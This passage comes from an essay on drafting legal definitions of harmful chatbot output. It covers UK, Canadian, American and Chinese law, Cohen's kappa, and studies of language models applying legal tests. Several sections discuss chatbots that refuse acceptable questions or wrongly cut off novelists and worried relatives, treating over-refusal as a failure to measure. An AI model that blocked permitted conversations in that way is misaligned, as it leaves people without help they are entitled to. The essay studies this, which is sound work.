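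| Outcome (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Deaths, injuries and dollars after a disaster | "Foreseeable", "material", "expert-level" | Rare disasters that could happen in ways nobody can list beforehand |

Threats belong in a content rule because the words themselves cause the harm and a reader can identify them. Encouragement of suicide or violence is better treated as behaviour, since a series of mild replies may do more harm than one shocking reply, and testers can run long scripted conversations to look for the pattern. The definition of the behaviour still needs the limits that a good content definition would have, or it will also cover encouraging someone to try a risky sport such as skiing.

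Rules on dangerous instructions should combine outcome and content. The possible outcome can identify which subjects deserve a rule, such as nerve agents, whose misuse could kill hundreds of people. The rule itself should then describe the content, for example a workable synthesis route, in terms that a chemist can apply to a transcript. A published list of forbidden details would help attackers, so the statute should name the subject and leave the finer detail to a restricted document. Advice on committing an ordinary murder is harder to define. The same sentence about when a building is busiest could help a caterer or a gunman, and only what the user has already said distinguishes them. A drafter who wants to cover such advice has to define it as a response to the user's stated intention, not by the answer alone.

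## How tightly to write the rule and where to put the detail

After choosing what to define, a drafter must decide how much of the definition to settle in advance. With tight wording, companies and users know what the rule covers, and officials can't easily stretch a number or a closed list to reach speech they dislike. These are largely the same reasons that underlie the vagueness doctrine.

Loosely worded rules stay current longer. Reset.Tech Australia argued in a submission to the Australian government that any list of content types, however long, would quickly go out of date. The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposes a duty to keep people safe online "so far as is reasonably practicable", which a service would breach by failing to take reasonable steps. Nobody will need to amend that wording when the technology changes, but a company can't tell from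 it which steps are reasonable.

### Open texture

No drafter can remove every doubtful case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where competent speakers disagree, a feature Hart called "open texture". Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone therefore has to choose between the child's pleasure and a quiet park when the first toy car arrives.

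"Threat" has the same structure. "I'll stab you tonight" is a core case, while a photograph of an ex-wife's front door, sent without comment, is an edge case. New technology creates more edge cases. In Canada's Bill C-34, terrorist content includes content that encourages "a person" to commit an attack. The bill's definition of "person" includes corporations, trusts and partnerships but doesn't mention software. If one AI agent urges another to carry out an ideological attack on a power station, the clause on encouragement probably doesn't apply, but the clause on content that "facilitates" an attack probably does. Overlapping clauses are useful here because they cover a case that the drafters may never have considered.

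Hart first used the park example in 1958, and the American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied the same year that even a word's core meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop people from mounting a working army truck, which is certainly a vehicle, on a pedestal as a war memorial. His objection applies to software too. If a woman pastes her ex-husband's threat into a chatbot to ask for advice, the words clearly fit the core meaning of "threat". Software using a definition that ignores how someone is using the words will classify her as dangerous.

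### The cost of deciding in advance

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treated the choice between a bright-line rule and an open standard as a question of when to work out the law's content. Legislators can do it before anyone acts, or leave it to a court or official afterwards. A rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it or pay a lawyer to predict how a court will, so the choice depends heavily on how often the law will be used.

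Suppose a bright-line rule costs $2,000,000 to write and $1 per use, while an open standard costs $200,000 to write and $10 per use. After 200,000 uses, each has cost $2.2 million in total, and beyond that point the rule is cheaper. A chatbot that applied either one to ten million messages a day would reach 200,000 uses in under half an hour.

That result leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the rule fits the harm less well, and its extra errors do $5 of damage per use on average. The rule then costs $6 per use, including errors, and the break-even point moves to 450,000 uses. If the extra errors cost $9 or more per use, the rule never becomes cheaper, because high volume multiplies the mistakes along with the savings. A drafter should estimate the cost of errors before recommending a bright line because it will be used often.

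Kaplow also separated this choice from the choice between simple and complex law. An age limit and a tax code are both rules in his sense. A rule settled in advance can therefore contain many conditions, and software can apply a long list of them with less effort than a police officer can.

Using software to apply a legal standard is another reason to spell out the detail in advance. A judge can decide what "reasonable" means after the event, but engineers have to decide before a chatbot opens to the public, when they write instructions for the classifier and pick a cut-off score. They turn the open standard into a detailed rule, which the company usually doesn't publish. Legislators can't avoid the need for this detail, but they can influence who writes it and whether the public sees it.

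A modern language model can also apply an open instruction, such as "stop if the threat is serious", for a fraction of a cent. That removes much of the cost per use that Kaplow describes. Inconsistency remains a problem because models can shift between readings of the same principle, as He and colleagues found.

One reason to leave some wording open is that new products may not fit a tight definition. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the Substack writer arcanistzed calls Bill C-34's definition of a chatbot service too brittle because it requires access through a website or application. The definition does not clearly cover an AI plush toy that talks to a child, although the child can form the same kind of attachment to it as to a chatbot. It also lets the government exclude systems by regulation but not add them.

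Evasion is another problem, because people can avoid a trigger once it is published. If a law cut off anyone who typed "kill", users who mean harm would soon choose a different word. A drafter also can't list all the context that distinguishes a stalker's message from a novelist's.

### Dividing the detail between layers

Drafters usually divide the definition between a statute, delegated rules and guidance. For a hypothetical duty to end a conversation when a user expresses a serious intention to kill or injure somebody, the statute would contain the elements: the user expresses their own intention, the intended act is serious violence, and the target is a person. It would also exclude fiction and quotation. Delegated rules would set the size of service covered, the time allowed for a response and the number of scripted conversations in a compliance test. Guidance would give examples, such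 as an employee who says he could strangle his boss.

A drafter can decide where each part of the rule belongs by asking what changing it would affect. Legislators should vote on changes that affect what people may say or whose conversations get cut off, while a regulator can decide changes that affect only how a company demonstrates compliance. For example, a regulator could raise the number of test conversations from 1,000 to 5,000 on its own, but should not be able to delete the exclusion for fiction.

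Guidance normally doesn't bind anyone, but a company facing a large fine will treat an official example as an instruction. A regulator should therefore consult on its examples before publishing them, and include many examples of conversations that companies should leave alone.

### Britain's retreat from "legal but harmful"

Britain tried to give companies duties about an open category of lawful speech, then dropped most of the plan. The Online Safety Bill, as introduced in March 2022, would have required the largest services to assess the risks from content that was legal but "harmful to adults" and to state in their terms of service how they would treat it. Ministers would have named the main types later, by regulation. The bill did not require companies to delete any of this material.

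Critics of the UK's Online Safety Bill feared that companies would delete content that was legal but harmful to adults, to be safe, even though the bill didn't require them to. They also feared that ministers could lengthen the list of such content. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for leader of the governing Conservative Party, said that Parliament should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". In November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would remove the duties covering this content. The final Act requires the largest services to apply their own terms consistently and to give adults tools for filtering certain content, such as encouragement of suicide.

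Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services to manage illegal content and content harmful to children. Content harmful to children includes listed types, such as bullying, and any other kind of content presenting "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". Parliament kept this open category for children, although it had rejected similar wording for adults.

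For adults, the Act mainly borrows definitions from existing criminal offences. Companies therefore work with offences whose elements are already settled, but their content moderators must judge questions normally left to a jury. Section 192 makes this easier by setting a lower threshold. A service should treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence could succeed. It only has to consider the relevant information reasonably available to it.

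The communications regulator, Ofcom, published its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* in December 2024 to help services do this. The guidance takes offences apart into conduct, state of mind and defences, and explains what might support an inference about each. For the old offence of threatening to kill, a moderator can work through three questions:

1. Does the post threaten to kill the recipient or somebody else?
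2. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that the poster intended the recipient to fear that the threat would be carried out?
3. Are there reasonable grounds to infer a lawful excuse, such as self-defence?

Each step still requires judgement, but a reviewer can see at which step two moderators disagreed. If both saw a threat but only one inferred an intention to frighten, more training on the meaning of "threat" won't help.

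Section 192 also covers content written by software, where most offences fail because they require a mental element. If a bot generated the content, the service applies that element to the person it may assume controls the bot, or to the actual controller if known. This works well for a spammer with a thousand fake accounts. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because the user chose the request, the company trained the model, and either might count as the controller.

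The British method relies on "reasonable grounds to infer", a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a service may remove a post as illegal even when no court would convict its author. A company can also avoid judging legality by banning a wider class of speech in its own terms of service, which is cheaper than having moderators study criminal law.

### Canada's "adequate measures"

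Bill C-34 defines harmful content more precisely than it defines what companies must do. Its seven kinds of harmful content have long definitions, but the chatbot duties in sections 49 and 53 require only "adequate" measures.

arcanistzed objects that Parliament explains adequacy elsewhere in the bill. Age checks must be effective and must protect and then destroy personal information. For labels on AI-generated images, the Digital Safety Commission must consider technical feasibility and the risk of labelling real pictures by mistake. For chatbots the operator gets no such help. arcanistzed proposes several factors, including how far the operator controls the underlying model and how often its measures would wrongly interrupt harmless conversations.

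Diver's complaint about lists of factors applies here, but those two factors would still improve the bill. The regulator should have to consider that a small company renting another firm's model can change its filters and instructions but can't retrain it. The factor on wrongful interruptions would partly make up for the lack of protection for chatbot users' expression.

The bill also postpones many decisions. The law firm Gowling WLG counted at least 31 subjects on which the Commission could make regulations and at least 19 decisions reserved for the Governor in Council (in practice, the federal cabinet). Cabinet would decide how many users a service needs before the law applies to it and define "significant psychological or physical harm". Until the Commission has a chairperson and two other members, the chairperson alone could exercise all its powers.

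In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to regulation. One MP argued that settling them all would have produced a 1,500-page bill, which Geist calls implausible. The Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, appointing the regulator and issuing rules or guidance would probably take 12 to 18 months or more. During that time, a ban on accounts for under-16s could already apply, with no agreed criteria for the exemption that services are supposed to earn. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Emily Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the ban until the Commission can examine safety plans and grant exemptions. By the same reasoning, any duty that depends on delegated rules shouldn't begin before those rules exist.

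The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) argues that regulations will let the Commission adjust duties to emerging risks and new technology. Its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that the categories of harm are clearly defined while services keep flexibility in how they respond, and that the Commission must consider users' freedom of expression in all its regulations and guidelines. Penalties are also subject to a due diligence defence, according to Osler, so a company has some protection against an unexpected reading of "adequate".

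This is a reasonable defence of "adequate", because nobody in Parliament knows which safety technique will work best in three years, and regulations can add specific measures to both chatbot duties. It is a weaker defence of the powers that change what the law covers. The list of harmful chatbot behaviours in section 53, for example, ends with any other behaviour that regulations prescribe. The government could use that power to add a new form of manipulation, but a later government could add a form of political persuasion. The list of harmful content can't be extended this way. Parliament could close the list of behaviours too, or at least require any addition to resemble the listed behaviours and carry a comparable risk of physical or psychological harm.

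As for the 1,500 pages, arcanistzed's factors for both sections would fit on one.

### American agencies after *Loper Bright*

An American drafter who leaves an agency to define a statute's terms has to do so more explicitly than before. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from an agency's expertise, but they can't defer to its reading merely because the wording is unclear.

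Suppose Congress required chatbots to prevent "harmful manipulation" and left the phrase undefined. Under *Chevron*, an agency could have defined it, and courts would probably have accepted the definition. Now a company could ask a judge to adopt a different reading, and it might take several years to settle which one applied.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a statute may still give an agency authority to define a particular term, to fill in details, or to regulate under a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". A court then determines the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A drafter should therefore delegate expressly, with wording such as "'manipulative technique' has the meaning that the Commission gives it by regulation", followed by the harm that the regulation must address and any conduct it can't include. Those limits also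 help satisfy the separate constitutional requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on judicial review, so it doesn't control how California's courts treat California's agencies. A definition that violates the First Amendment is invalid even if the legislature delegated the power to write it. Since *Vavilov* (2019), Canadian courts have normally asked whether a regulator's interpretation was reasonable, which would give the Digital Safety Commission more room to interpret its statute than an American agency has.

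### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in attaching numbers to harmful AI output. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out how companies should assess their services before filing with the authorities. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turned those requirements into a national standard and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing and registration of services.

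Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from inciting subversion of state power to promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The main test figures are the same in 2024 and 2025.

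| What the company prepares or tests | Required size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| Questions for testing output, updated monthly | 2,000, with at least 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 sampled questions contain none of the 31 risks |
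| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks | It refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled questions |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 on each listed subject, such as China's political system, history, gender and health | It refuses no more than 5% of 300 sampled questions |
| Training data | 4,000 items checked by hand, and 10% of the data checked with software | At least 96% acceptable by hand and 98% by software |

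Companies must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. TC260 recommended sizes for the keyword library and question banks, using the word "should", but required the pass marks, using "shall". The 2025 text puts the 90% mark in its main requirements and most of the other testing figures in an appendix of reference methods.

The procedure is exact, but the categories it tests for are vague. The first group includes "harming the national image" and undermining "social stability", and four of the five groups end with a catch-all such as "other types of discriminatory content". Each company writes its own question bank and may run its own assessment. One company could treat criticism of the government's flood response as harm to the national image, while another treated it as a question its chatbot should answer. Both could score 95%,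 because the score measures how often a chatbot's answers match its own company's interpretation of the categories.

An overall pass mark can also hide a complete failure on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a question bank concern terrorism, a chatbot could give a forbidden answer to all 50 and still score 97.5% by answering the rest correctly. A legislature that wants to use pass rates should set a separate mark for each serious risk and have someone other than the company write at least some of the questions. It also has to define the risks well enough for the question-writers to agree on the answers.

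The Chinese design's limit on refusing acceptable questions is worth copying because it measures excessive caution, which most Western proposals only mention as a concern. A similar test for Bill C-34 could include novelists, worried relatives and students of history, and measure how often the chatbot cut them off. The Chinese choice of subjects would be a poor model, since a chatbot can pass by giving the official answer to a question about the political system.

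The 2025 standard also replaced the clearest numerical threshold in the earlier document with vaguer wording. In 2024, companies were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. The new text uses "many times" in a row or "a certain number of times" in a day, and requires the company to announce the rule to users. Companies now choose the threshold, but they are still meant to fix it in advance.

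### Drafting devices

The sample wording below is invented. It relates to a duty to end a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure a person.

| Device | Sample wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "Serious injury" *means* a wound, a broken bone, a burn or loss of consciousness | Officials or companies adding new harms by analogy |
| "For greater certainty" clause | For greater certainty, a user does not express an intention solely because the user is angry | A misreading that the drafter can already foresee |
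| Exclusion | This section does not apply to dialogue for a work of fiction | A clear rule covering harmless speech |
| Safe harbour | An operator that takes the measures in the code complies with this section | Companies blocking far too much because they can't tell what is enough |
| Worked illustration | A writes, "I will stab Tom when he gets in." This section applies. B writes, "This deadline will kill me." It does not | Readers agreeing on the words but disagreeing about cases |
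| Review and expiry | The code expires after three years unless Parliament renews it | Outdated detail staying in force because nobody looks at it |

In a legal definition, "means" normally closes a list and "includes" leaves it open. Bill C-34 provides that harmful content "means" seven listed categories, so a regulator can't add an eighth by interpretation. A closed list can miss cases it should cover, as the sample list above does by omitting poisoning that causes no loss of consciousness. A drafter who isn't confident the list is complete should define the general idea and use the list as examples.

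A "for greater certainty" clause is useful when drafters can predict an argument about what a law means. Bill C-34 uses one to confirm that live-streaming and pornography sites can be social media services, and another to distinguish hatred from dislike. Drafters should use few of these clauses, because a long list invites lawyers to ask why another doubtful case is missing.

Exclusions can also create gaps between parts of a law. Bill C-34 exempts private messaging features on social media and other online services but has no similar exemption for chatbot conversations, which users may consider equally private. Under section 12, the Act does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, yet section 51 requires a chatbot to react immediately when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, which software can't do without examining every message. The two sections are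 compatible because a user's statement of intention need not be "harmful content", but a sentence explaining how they relate would save operators from guessing.

Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's code counts as complying with the corresponding duty. This safe harbour suits small companies, which can follow a published list instead of paying lawyers to interpret "proportionate". But a large company might stop at the list even when its own tests reveal another danger. A drafter can withdraw the protection where the company knew of a serious risk that the code didn't address. The 2024 Chinese document instead let a company depart from a requirement if it could show that its own measures achieved the same safety effect.

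Worked illustrations are rare in Canadian and American statutes but have a long history elsewhere. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 included short examples beneath many offences. Under criminal intimidation, it gave the example of a man who threatens to burn another's house to make him drop a lawsuit, and stated that he is guilty. Illustrations suit AI rules particularly well because engineers can turn them into tests. They should include cases just inside and just outside the rule, since an obvious murder threat doesn't show readers where the line is. A company must also train its classifier on more than the published examples, or the classifier will pass the tests but miss new variations.

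Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law gave police new powers of preventive arrest that would lapse after five years unless Parliament extended them. In 2007 the House of Commons refused, and the powers lapsed until Parliament restored them in 2013. According to Geist, the Conservative MP Tamara Kronis pointed out that Bill C-34's temporary restrictions have no expiry date. An expiry date is better suited to a code or a list of measures than to the basic definition of a threat. If the definition lapsed during an election campaign, every duty that relied on it would lapse too.

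## Turning a definition into questions and measuring agreement

Before a definition becomes law, its drafter can test whether readers will apply it consistently. The drafter breaks the definition into yes-or-no questions, asks several people to answer them about the same messages, and measures how often their answers match.

### Six questions about a threat

The American definition of a true threat breaks down into the six questions below. A message is a true threat only if the answer to all six is yes.

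| Question | Can a reader answer it from the text alone? |
|---|---|
| Do the words describe future violence against a person? | Usually |
| Would the violence be unlawful? | Usually, though "if he breaks in again, I'll shoot" may describe self-defence |
| Is the target a particular person or group? | Often, though "him" may refer to someone named in an earlier message |
| Does the writer mean that he will do it himself? | Often, though a quotation or a line from a novel can look the same |
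| Would a reasonable recipient see a real possibility that he will? | Only in part, because it depends on who the two people are and what has happened between them |
| Did the writer consciously disregard a substantial risk that others would see a threat? | No |

For the invented message about killing a brother tonight, the answer to the first four questions is yes. The last two need evidence from outside the message. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that hate speech detection software can classify a text only by its content and form, which often reveal neither the writer's intent nor the effect on the victim.

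Marking the questions this way shows which parts of a definition software can't apply. Section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34, which sets out when a chatbot must break off a conversation, requires little more than the questions about violence and the writer's own intention. An operator can try to answer both from a chat log. If Parliament put the American definition into that section, operators would have to guess the answers to the last two questions for every user.

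The drafter also has to decide what happens when a question has no answer. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) used six yes-or-no questions to cover the German offences of insult and defamation. If a post makes a damaging factual claim, such as that a mayor took a bribe, the questions stop without a decision because a court would need evidence of whether the claim was true. They counted undecided posts as not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused, but said that counting them as punishable would be defensible in a tool that only flags posts for human review. An AI rule should state which choice applies, because otherwise each company will make its own.

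Some definitions contain alternatives as well as requirements, and a drafter can draw such a definition as a tree. The German offence of incitement to hatred requires an attack, a protected target and a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The attack can be incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures, so a yes to either meets that requirement. The target can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual who belongs to one.

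*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) gives a difficult example, a post that used a slang word for ethnic Germans, called them subhuman and said they deserved to be wiped out. The post called for violence, and ethnic Germans are a protected group. But von Cossel concludes that it isn't punishable under this provision, because the majority in Germany doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that a disturbance of the public peace requires. Many readers will dislike that result, but they can see from the tree that they disagree with only one of its three answers.

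### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two lawyers use a draft definition of a threat to label 100 posts. Both say yes to the same 10 posts and no to the same 70. They disagree about the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 of them. They agree on 80% of the posts, which seems fairly good.

Much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each lawyer said yes to 20 posts and no to 80. If they had handed out those labels at random, without reading anything, both would have said yes to 4% of the posts (0.2 × 0.2) and no to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far they got beyond chance as a share of how far they could have got:

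kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call a value between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only conventions. The counts show the problem more plainly, since the lawyers agreed on only 10 of the 30 posts in which at least one of them found a threat.

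Kappa also depends on the mix of posts. If the lawyers had both said yes to 40 posts, both said no to 40, and disagreed on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 of them, they would still have agreed on 80%. Chance agreement would have been 50%, and kappa 0.6. A drafter comparing two versions of a definition should therefore test both on the same posts.

A hundred posts are too few for most purposes. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, so if a redraft raised kappa to 0.50, the drafter couldn't be confident that the new wording had helped. With 1,000 posts in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.45.

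The test is more useful if the lawyers record an answer to each of the six questions, because the answers, like the steps in Ofcom's guidance, show where the lawyers disagree. If 14 of the 20 disputes were about whether a reasonable recipient would see a real possibility of violence, the drafter could specify how much that recipient knows. For example, the definition could tell readers to assume a person who has seen the whole conversation but has never met the writer.

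### Prosecutors, laypeople and law students

Early hate speech research showed that questions like these can help people without legal training. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) split a 2008 EU law into smaller decisions. The law requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Annotators decided whether a post targeted such a group or one of its members, and whether it incited hatred or violence. A post counted as punishable if it did both.

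The researchers first ran a trial with 156 invented posts and the German version of the offence. They couldn't use real posts, because the participating prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every punishable one. The prosecutors relied on their training, while one group of laypeople had only the text of the statute and another had the questions. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) reports agreement, measured by kappa, of 0.79 for the experts, 0.31 for laypeople with the statute and 0.48 for laypeople with the questions. The questions closed about a third of the gap between laypeople and experts. The statute was precise enough for prosecutors, who know decades of case law, but a content moderator who reads only the statute is closer to the laypeople.

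Two paid laypeople labelled all 1,000 posts in the full dataset, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. On whether a post was punishable, the laypeople agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.33, and with the lawyer at 0.43 and 0.37. They agreed more on whether a post had a protected target (0.53) and whether it incited anything (0.56). Zufall and colleagues concluded that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation.

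That conclusion needs some care, because the label "punishable" followed automatically from the earlier answers, with no legal interpretation at the final step. A disagreement about either the target or the incitement could therefore change the label. Only about 40 posts were punishable, which also tends to lower kappa. The difficulty with interpretation was within one of the earlier questions, where the laypeople's kappa was 0.56 on inciting violence but 0.11 on inciting hatred. The hatred figure is uncertain because the final dataset had only 14 such posts, but the gap still suggests that readers of Bill C-34 will find its violence category easier to apply consistently than its hatred category.

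*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) used eleven definitions: two sections of Canada's Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media companies. Its legal experts were ten law students with an average of two years of legal education. At least three students labeled each of 488 posts as violating a definition, not violating one, or unclear, and the majority decided the label.

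Only 22 posts violated any definition, and another 28 were unclear. Agreement was 0.623 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. This level of agreement is encouraging, but the experiment can't show which of the eleven definitions was clearest. Most described similar conduct and differed mainly in whom they protected, and the researchers merged the similar ones in a second round of labelling.

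The same researchers also gave the definitions to language models of the time. On an enlarged set of posts, GPT-4 scored 92.5 out of 100 overall, but only 41.4 when the three possible answers counted equally. The overall score was high mostly because nearly all the posts were harmless. GPT-4 also made basic mistakes, such as treating a post that called women objects as a violation of the ban on advocating genocide.

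### Newer models and legal definitions

A model can give the right label without applying the law. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reported that models often ignored the legal text they were given and relied on what they had learned in pretraining. Ludwig and colleagues tested for this using 150 of the invented German posts. They asked models whether a post was punishable under the section on incitement to hatred, then repeated the question with the wrong section number.

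When the prompt gave only the section number for incitement to hatred, the model Command R+ agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.32. Its kappa rose to 0.52 when the researchers instead asked about section 123, which concerns trespass, and was 0.41 for section 1000, which doesn't exist. The model was evidently judging whether the posts were nasty. When the prompt included the full text of the trespass section, its kappa fell to 0.07, as it should for a law that has nothing to do with hatred. Anyone who uses a model to test a draft definition should also run an irrelevant one, because if the labels barely change, the results can't be used to judge the draft.

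These were small or older models, and more recent work shows that they do much better when software makes them answer one question at a time. Von Cossel compared three ways of applying the German offence to 868 posts from the Zufall dataset. The first gave a model only the name of the offence. The second gave it the law, definitions and steps in a single prompt. The third had it answer each question in the tree separately, and ordinary software combined the answers.

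Precision is the share of flagged posts that are punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the model flags. With the tree, three of the six models reached a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89. Without it, no model's precision exceeded 0.49, so more than half the flags were wrong. For example, most models flagged Holocaust denial, although a different subsection covers it. Supplying the same legal material in one long prompt didn't reliably help.

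Results from the other three models show how fragile this method is. GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the punishable posts with the tree, because one mistaken "no" on a required question clears a post. The headline figures are also too favourable, because they leave out 132 posts on which the two laypeople had disagreed, and these are probably the hardest. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind the method. On a separate sample of 102 posts labelled by a lawyer, GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22. Nine punishable posts are too few to rank models, but the drop in false alarms is hard to dismiss.

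Building the tree took a legal researcher about three hours, and testing it on about 50 other cases took another four or five. A legislature could spend that much time on every important definition in a bill.

The German defamation study used a larger set of 3,263 tweets, about 13% of them criminal. Gnadt and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1, giving the criminal and lawful groups of tweets equal weight. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, scored 0.440 when given only the numbers and titles of the offences. It scored 0.716 when it answered the six questions separately, with similar labelled tweets as examples. The researchers added the questions and the examples at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the questions alone. However, asking the questions separately also gave the best average results for three of the four open models tested.

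Even the best of these results wouldn't justify letting software decide alone. In their best set-ups, the open models missed between 26% and 57% of criminal tweets. The strongest, a version of Google's Gemma, caught 74%, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful. A crude program that copied the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.644, which beat most set-ups of the smaller models. The researchers recommend using models to sort posts for human review.

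### Hazard lists and classifiers that read a policy

AI companies already use written definitions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a list of twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. A chatbot's reply falls into the violent crimes category if it enables, encourages or endorses such crimes. These lists are useful for checking whether a bill omits a kind of harm, but they make poor legal definitions because their purpose is to test products. For example, "endorses" would cover a reply that defends John Brown's armed raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859, as many American historians do.

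Older classifiers learned their categories from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a definition meant relabelling examples and retraining. Some newer ones take the definition as input each time they are used. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, takes a list of categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a whole written policy and explains its answers. OpenAI tested it by supplying several policies at once and counting a result as correct only if the model was right under all of them. The larger version was correct a little less than half the time.

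A policy-reading classifier would let a drafter test changes in wording quickly. The drafter could run it on 1,000 messages under a draft that says "could cause" serious injury, change the words to "is likely to cause", and run it again the same afternoon. The messages whose labels changed would show the amendment's practical effect, at least as the classifier applies it. If no labels changed, either the two phrases make no difference to those messages or the classifier isn't using the wording. Running it again with an irrelevant definition would help to tell which, because the labels should change if the classifier is using the definition.

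### Fifty-six rules and five model judges

The largest test of whether models interpret rules the same way comes from He and colleagues. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and reworded them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models acted as judges: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama. Each judge read a real conversation between a person and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot's reply followed a rule.

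The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the judges says yes to a conversation, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When all five judges agree, entropy is 0. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. Averaging the entropy over many conversations gives each rule a score for how much the judges disagree when applying it.

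All five judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of the two required replies to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection from discrimination. The other required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

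The words in these rules aren't difficult, so judges more likely disagree because the rules don't specify when they apply. A reply that gives a user the pancake recipe they asked for doesn't clearly recognize anybody's right to equality. One judge might fail it for that reason, while another might pass it because equality never came up. He and colleagues point out that the usual method of training models on written principles has no step for checking whether a principle is relevant. Statutes avoid the problem by starting with a condition, as in "if a user expresses an intention to kill".

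The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions based on the canons that American courts use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" instruction, a judge had to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under the "broad" one, it had to consider what the rule's author was trying to achieve. Other instructions included treating a list as complete and not stretching a rule to cases it doesn't mention. The researchers tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most.

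With no instruction, disagreement was the highest or nearly the highest for all five rules. No single instruction worked for every rule. Most of the twelve reduced disagreement about the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one reduced it on balance for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without an instruction, the models usually leaned towards broad readings, though by different amounts and not for every rule. So if a legislature gives no guidance on interpretation, software won't read the law neutrally, and the reading will depend on which model the company uses.

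A drafter can borrow this idea without citing any canons. In doubtful cases, a clause could apply the narrower meaning to a duty to report a user to the police and the broader meaning to a duty to show a crisis hotline number. The drafter could then test whether the clause makes readers more consistent.

### Letting a model rewrite the rule

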